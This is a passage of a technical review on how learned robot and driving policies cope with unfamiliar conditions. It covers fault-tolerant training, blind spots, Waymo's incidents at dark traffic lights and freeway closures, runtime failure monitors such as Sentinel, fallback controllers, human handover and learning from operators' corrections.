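Training on faults helped much less in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues when the policy had no estimate of which joints were weak. They tested many combinations of weakened joints, with strengths of 70, 50, 30 or 0% of normal:

| Simulated task | Trained without faults | Trained with weak joints | Weak joints and strength estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
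| Go2 on flat ground (reward) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged Cassie on flat ground (reward) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Simple walker running backwards (reward) | 184 | 239 | 318 |
| Arm stacking a cube (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

The policies in the middle column trained on the same faults, but without the ten-step history that the estimates come from. Some of the gain in the last column may therefore come from the history itself rather than the estimates. Estimates for individual joints do seem to help, because a version with only one overall strength value reached 82% of the full system's performance.

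In the tests with Go2 and Cassie, the policy outputs how far each joint should move from a default angle, and the simulated fault shrinks this movement. At zero strength, the joint holds its default angle, which is closer to a jammed joint than to a dead motor. A real joint without power swings freely under the robot's weight, so a policy could pass this test without ever being tested on a limp leg.

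Many projects train and test on the same list of faults. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), for example, uses four conditions for the Go2, from normal walking to damage so severe that the robot must drag its body. Such a test shows that a policy has learned to handle the listed faults. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that robustness to predefined faults does not fully carry over to failures outside the training distribution, though newer methods adapt better to them.

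Held-out tests, which use conditions missing from training, are more informative, but the new condition often resembles the training conditions. The 60% thrust loss in *MAVEN* is a stronger version of a fault in the policy's training. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller designed for drone models it had not trained on. In simulation with weakened motors, it succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 86% for earlier adaptive methods. The drone in such a test can be new, but the type of fault is still familiar. A harder test would expose a policy trained only on weak motors to a jammed joint or a broken propeller.

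### Situations that look the same to the policy

Sometimes two situations that call for different actions look identical in the policy's inputs. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, its network represents an ambulance as a large white car, so the car drives on instead of pulling over. The paper calls such situations blind spots.

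More training with the same inputs can't fix this. Suppose one in 1,000 large white vehicles is an ambulance on a call. A needless stop costs 1 point, and blocking an ambulance costs $C$. A policy that can't tell them apart has to treat all large white vehicles alike. Pulling over is better on average if

$$0.001\,C > 0.999$$

that is, if $C$ is above 999. With a cost of 500, the best policy blocks every ambulance. With a cost of 2,000, it pulls over for every white van, which would look like hesitation to anyone watching. More data would give a better estimate of how common ambulances are, but the policy would still have only these two options.

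Varying the colour or size of the simulated cars would not help either. The simulator has to include ambulances, and the policy needs an input that registers the siren or the flashing lights. Blind spots are also hard to detect from the policy's own confidence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that this confidence can be high where the policy is wrong, because those situations look like ones from its training. They propose using human feedback to learn where blind spots are likely and asking a person for help there. They tested this in two simple games.

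### Closed roads and dark traffic lights

Varying physical parameters such as the road's friction or the brightness of the sky will never produce a closed road. Engineers can simulate one with cones, signs and police cars, but they have to think of it first.

In 2026, several driverless Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The cars failed by continuing to drive, not by dithering. A learned policy may not have been to blame, since an outdated map, a failure to detect the cones or a hand-written rule could have caused the same behaviour.

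During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and that the power cut caused so many requests at once that some answers came late. On this account, the cars had a suitable rule for dark lights and some were waiting for staff to respond, so the incident does not show that a learned policy froze in an unfamiliar state.

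A test with one car at one dark intersection would probably not have revealed this. Ten people who each need 30 seconds to answer a request can together answer 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will stand still for 15 minutes.

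## Detecting an unfamiliar state and recovering from it

When a Waymo car stopped at a dark traffic light, its software could request human help. A learned policy alone has no such step, because it outputs an action for every input, however unfamiliar. Engineers have to add a monitor that raises an alarm and a procedure for responding to it. In laboratory tests, the better monitors catch most failures. Recovery is harder and depends on how much time the machine has and whether it can stop somewhere safe.

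### From a signal to an alarm

A runtime monitor tracks a warning signal while the policy controls the machine. Each of the common signals has a typical weakness:

| Signal | Typical weakness |
|---|---|
| Successive plans disagree | Misses an arm that calmly repeats one plan |
| The camera image is far from the training images, measured in the network's internal features | Raises alarms at harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth |
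| Several networks trained for the same job disagree | Misses errors that they all share |
| The task makes no progress | Takes time, and needs a sensor that shows progress |

Agia built a monitor called Sentinel that checks both plan disagreement and progress. The check for disagreement works like this:

1. The policy predicts a chunk of actions, executes the first few and predicts again, so the old and new plans overlap. With 16 actions predicted and eight executed, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one.
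2. A diffusion policy produces a different plan on every random draw, so comparing one old plan with one new plan would partly measure luck. The monitor draws a batch of plans each time and measures how far apart the two batches are.
3. It adds up these distances from the start of the run.
4. Before deployment, engineers record the totals of successful runs in familiar conditions. Agia used 50 runs for each simulated task and ten for a real one, and set the threshold at the level that 95% of the totals stay below.
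5. If the total passes the threshold during a later run, the monitor raises an alarm.

Adding up the distances catches small disagreements that persist. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a healthy run adds 0.8 with each new plan, reaching 16 after 20 plans. A jittery run that adds 1.5 each time triggers the alarm at the 14th plan. But a healthy run slow enough to need 26 plans would also trigger it. *FailureSpot* (2026) instead scores each moment separately against a threshold that changes during the run and is also calibrated on successful runs.

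Calibration of this kind limits false alarms, but it needs enough runs. With only ten, even a threshold set at the highest total leaves up to a 1 in 11 chance of a false alarm on a similar eleventh run. Calibration also does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any given share of failures, which would require recordings of failures as well. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds that these guarantees assume calibration runs that are representative of deployment, which is often untrue for robots. The guarantees are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor is most needed.

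Agia tested several monitors on two simulated robots that had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. The disagreement check caught 99% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 7% of the successful runs. Monitors based on distance in a network's internal features caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run because they detected the unfamiliar box, which the policy could often handle.

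### Why a calm stall escapes the disagreement check

An arm that hovers above a cup may produce the same plan again and again, so the distances between plans are close to zero and the total barely rises. In the example above, a stalled arm that adds 0.1 per plan would need more than 200 plans to trigger the alarm. In Agia's simulated tests on policies that mostly failed by making no progress, the disagreement check caught only 44% of failures.

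Monitors that predict the next camera image and raise an alarm if the real one differs do even worse. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* that the view from a robot that isn't moving is very easy to predict. In their tests, alarms based on prediction error were less accurate than guessing.

Sentinel's progress check covers this gap. It gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, along with the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the run is failing. With both checks, Sentinel caught 93% of the failures that the disagreement check had mostly missed, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The model needed the video, since it raised an alarm in every successful run of the box task when it received only a single image.

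The model took 14 seconds on average to reply, so Agia leaves erratic motion to the faster disagreement check.

Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that had to tuck in a chair, using ten successful and ten failed runs. The disagreement check caught eight failures and the progress check caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. With only ten failures to detect, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70%.

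A progress check can also simply count the steps without progress. In the system of Shen and colleagues, an approach resets the counter only if the hand gets clearly closer to the target than it has been before. An arm that repeatedly swings towards a cup and away again therefore resets the counter only on the first swing.

The reliability of a progress check depends on its sensors. Wagh and colleagues trained a small network to estimate task progress from camera images, and raised an alarm when the estimate stopped rising. In simulation, the monitor caught 95% of stalls with 7% false alarms. On a real arm, it caught 50% of failures with 26% false alarms, which was not clearly better than chance in 45 trials. The team blames the external camera, which often could not show whether the gripper was holding anything. The real-robot monitor had scored almost perfectly when they tested it on objects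 from its training runs.

### Steering back towards familiar states

A small push or Tao and colleagues' language coach is used after the arm has stalled, but steering can begin earlier, as soon as the state looks unfamiliar.

Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, use the policy's own image-processing layers, which turn each camera image into a list of numbers $z$. They measure how unfamiliar the image is by its distance from the closest demonstration image $z_i$:

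$$\delta(z) = \min_i \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2$$

If $\delta$ exceeds a threshold, a second network predicts what $z$ would become under the plan the diffusion policy is forming. In the last few refinement passes, the method adjusts the plan to reduce the predicted distance. The second network learns from the demonstrations and from runs of half-trained policies, whose mistakes supply unfamiliar states without extra human work.

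In one test on a real robot, the task was to place a cup on a saucer, but the wrist camera initially showed neither. The ordinary policy moved the arm further in the wrong direction until a joint reached its limit. The steered policy tilted the camera down until the table came into view, then completed the task. On a harder task, fitting a belt around two pulleys, steering raised the number of successes from 22 to 30 out of 40, a difference that could be due to chance. In simulation, it raised the success rate from 68% to 85% on a two-armed hand-over and from 27% to 39% on hanging up a tool.

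Sun and Song note that the method corrects only short, local deviations. A familiar state is also not necessarily a good one. Cowling's frozen arms were at a starting pose that appeared in every demonstration, so $\delta$ might have been too small to trigger any steering. Even if the dim light had raised $\delta$ above the threshold, steering could not have removed the cause, because moving the arms would not have brightened the room.

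The recovery data matter a great deal. Son, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, used the method for an arm that dodges people and objects. Sensors on the arm detect anything nearby, including glass that a depth camera missed, and a separate controller moves the arm out of the way. This often leaves it somewhere the demonstrations never went. The team recorded such episodes, with an operator guiding the arm whenever it stalled, and trained the prediction network on them. They then tested resumption from eight displaced poses:

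| Recovery method | Completed tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 80 |
| Steering, trained on half-trained policies | 51 of 80 |
| Steering, trained on real avoidance | 73 of 80 |

The team also showed an example in which the arm simply stops when something comes near. The obstacle stayed where it was, so the arm stood still until time ran out. It avoided a collision but did not finish the task.

Sometimes the robot's pose is familiar but the scene has changed. Wagh and colleagues studied simulated chains of three kitchen skills, such as opening a drawer and then putting a bowl on a plate. The second policy had learned to move the bowl with the drawer closed. In the ten chains they focused on, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, but only 7.6% completed all three. Moving the arm back to its usual pose barely helped, but perfectly restoring the drawer and the other objects as well raised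 success to 51.8%.

One learned system closes the drawer after an alarm and tries again. It completed 26.5% of chains, compared with 12.9% when the robot spent the same extra time on retries. But closing the drawer is a mistake if the next skill needs it open. In one such chain, success fell from 32% to 21%. A recovery method therefore has to distinguish changes that obstruct the task from those that are part of it.

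All these methods require the robot to have enough time to move and a safe route back to familiar states. An arm over a table usually has both, but a drone tumbling towards a wall may have neither.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Another option is to take control away from the policy. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from the learned controller to a simple one that may only be able to stop or balance the machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies this architecture to a pendulum and a small rover.

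The switch has to come while the simple controller can still recover. At speed $v$, with a detection delay $t$ and braking $a$, a machine travels this far before it stops:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A half-second delay before braking adds 5 metres. Waiting 14 seconds for the vision-language model in Sentinel's progress check would add 140 metres, so that check can't protect a fast drone from a collision.

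Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between controllers can make a machine unstable. One remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it. Their rover's monitor checks safety limits such as speed and distance from obstacles. A rover that stands dithering in an empty corridor for an hour stays within such limits, so the monitor would not end the stall.

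A fallback also needs a safe state to reach. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) points out that a drone that lands blindly when its vision fails may come down in trees or on a road. The paper defines a recovery set as a group of states in which the machine can remain safe without the failed sensor. This would include a drone on the ground in an open field, but not a hovering drone, because its battery is running down.

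The controller accepts a plan only if the machine could still reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. A delivery drone might therefore have to take a longer route that stays close to open fields on every flight, even when nothing goes wrong.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation. In one example, an aircraft was steering along a runway by camera when rain began. Without a fallback, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. Their monitor's guarantee requires calibration runs in the new conditions, so engineers have to anticipate something like the rain.

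### Asking a person

A person may recognise an event that nobody simulated, but Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that handing over to a human is always safe. The San Francisco power cut supports their criticism. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but it does not report how many cars got stuck.

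Some of the stopped cars were a hazard while they waited for an answer. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars standing in the middle of intersections as other drivers swerved around them.

According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. The same event can therefore leave many machines needing help and cut them off from the people who could give it. Because the two problems share a cause, they coincide more often than independent faults would.

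Waymo later instructed its fleet to pull over and park, and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. Pulling over requires a safe place within reach, and information about power cuts does not help with other kinds of events.

### Testing the randomisation range before deployment

Engineers can also look for unfamiliar conditions before they let a policy control the real machine. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* presents UARL, a method that uses disagreement among several critics to decide whether a randomisation range is wide enough. The critics are networks that estimate the future reward of an action. Training makes their estimates accurate on runs from the normal simulator but pushes them off target on runs from a slightly randomised one, so that the critics disagree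 there.

The engineers then record real runs with a safe default controller and feed the recordings to the critics. If the critics' outputs differ widely, the real machine does not resemble the normal simulator, and the engineers keep the new policy in simulation. They add the randomised runs to the normal ones, widen the randomisation range, train the policy further and repeat the test.

The team tried this with ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, using ten real runs. A policy trained with simulated body mass varied by up to 1 kilogram walked stably in simulation but was rejected because the critics' estimates differed too much. A policy trained with a 3-kilogram range passed. It then succeeded in every 60-second walking trial on concrete, carpet and terrazzo with a 3-kilogram payload. These trials don't prove that the rejected policy would have failed, and the payload was within the wider training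 range.

UARL may also reveal that engineers are randomising the wrong thing. If the critics still disagree no matter how wide the range becomes, the UARL team recommends stopping and reconsidering the randomisation or the recordings. A missing motor delay, for example, might show up this way. But the method varies only one parameter at a time and, like offline randomisation, depends on recordings that represent the conditions the robot will meet.

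### Learning from an operator's corrections

Once a machine is in use, its failures show what training missed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a way to learn from them within hours. An operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The original policy stays unchanged, and a small network learns a correction to add to its command:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \Delta$$

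The training target for $\Delta$ is based on the difference between the operator's action and the base policy's command. Giving the small network the base command as an input turns out to be harmful. Suppose the base policy commands 10 millimetres to the right and the operator moves 12. The network should learn to add 2, but if it receives the base command, it can fit the same example by outputting 12 minus that command. If the socket is further away next time and the base policy commands 20, adding 2 gives 22, while the other rule cancels the 20 and gives 12 again.

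The team proves that when the network receives the base command as an input, learning the correction is mathematically the same as learning the operator's whole action from scratch. Adding the base command to any rule for the correction gives a rule for the whole action, with exactly the same error on every example. Training therefore does not favor building on what the base policy can already do, and a small network trained on little data is a poor replacement for that policy. Withholding the base command makes it much harder for the network to learn to cancel it, but not impossible, because the command depends on images that the network also receives.

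A simulated test in which a robot placed a soft pad on a target supports this. The base policy succeeded in 57.5% of runs, and adding a correcting network raised this to 95.0%. When that network also received the base policy's command, success was only 40.0%. In many of these failures, the gripper dithered above the target, making small back-and-forth adjustments until time ran out. The design of the network's inputs caused this dithering, without any fault in the machine.

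Operators slow down near a target, as they do in ordinary demonstrations. To keep the network from copying this hesitation, the team also built the training data from the operator's path but the base policy's step size. Without this change, success in the pad test fell to 77.5%.

The team also tested the method on a real arm that had to insert three kinds of plug into sockets, with ten trials per plug. The base policy had trained on five hours of demonstrations, and each of the other three methods used two hours of human work:

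| Method | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| Retraining on the takeovers (HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger) | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |
| RL with human help (HIL-SERL) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Online correction | 16 of 30 (53.3%) |

The method's lead over retraining is unlikely to be due to chance, but nearly half of the insertions still failed. It suits errors that recur, such as a plug that keeps landing beside its socket. When a new fault first occurs, an operator must still notice it in time and take over, and the correction shrinks towards zero in states where nobody has taken over.

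### Planned tests and real surprises

Researchers chose nearly all the unfamiliar conditions in these studies. Agia changed the sizes and positions of objects, Sun and Song changed starting poses and disturbed the commands, Son and colleagues moved obstacles into the arm's path, and the UARL team added a payload. The robots' own behaviour caused the stalls in the kitchen chains and the missed sockets, but the teams had picked tasks the policies were already known to struggle with. Only the power cut was a surprise, and it tested Waymo's arrangements for remote help rather than any of the research monitors.

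Neither Sentinel nor the steering methods were tested with a motor that weakened halfway through a task or a camera that froze. If a camera froze on a familiar picture, the distance from the training data would stay small and successive plans would probably agree. A progress check should still raise an alarm, because nothing in the picture changes, but steering could not help, since no action would change the picture. A stricter trial of any of these methods would have someone outside the team choose the faults after the thresholds are fixed.
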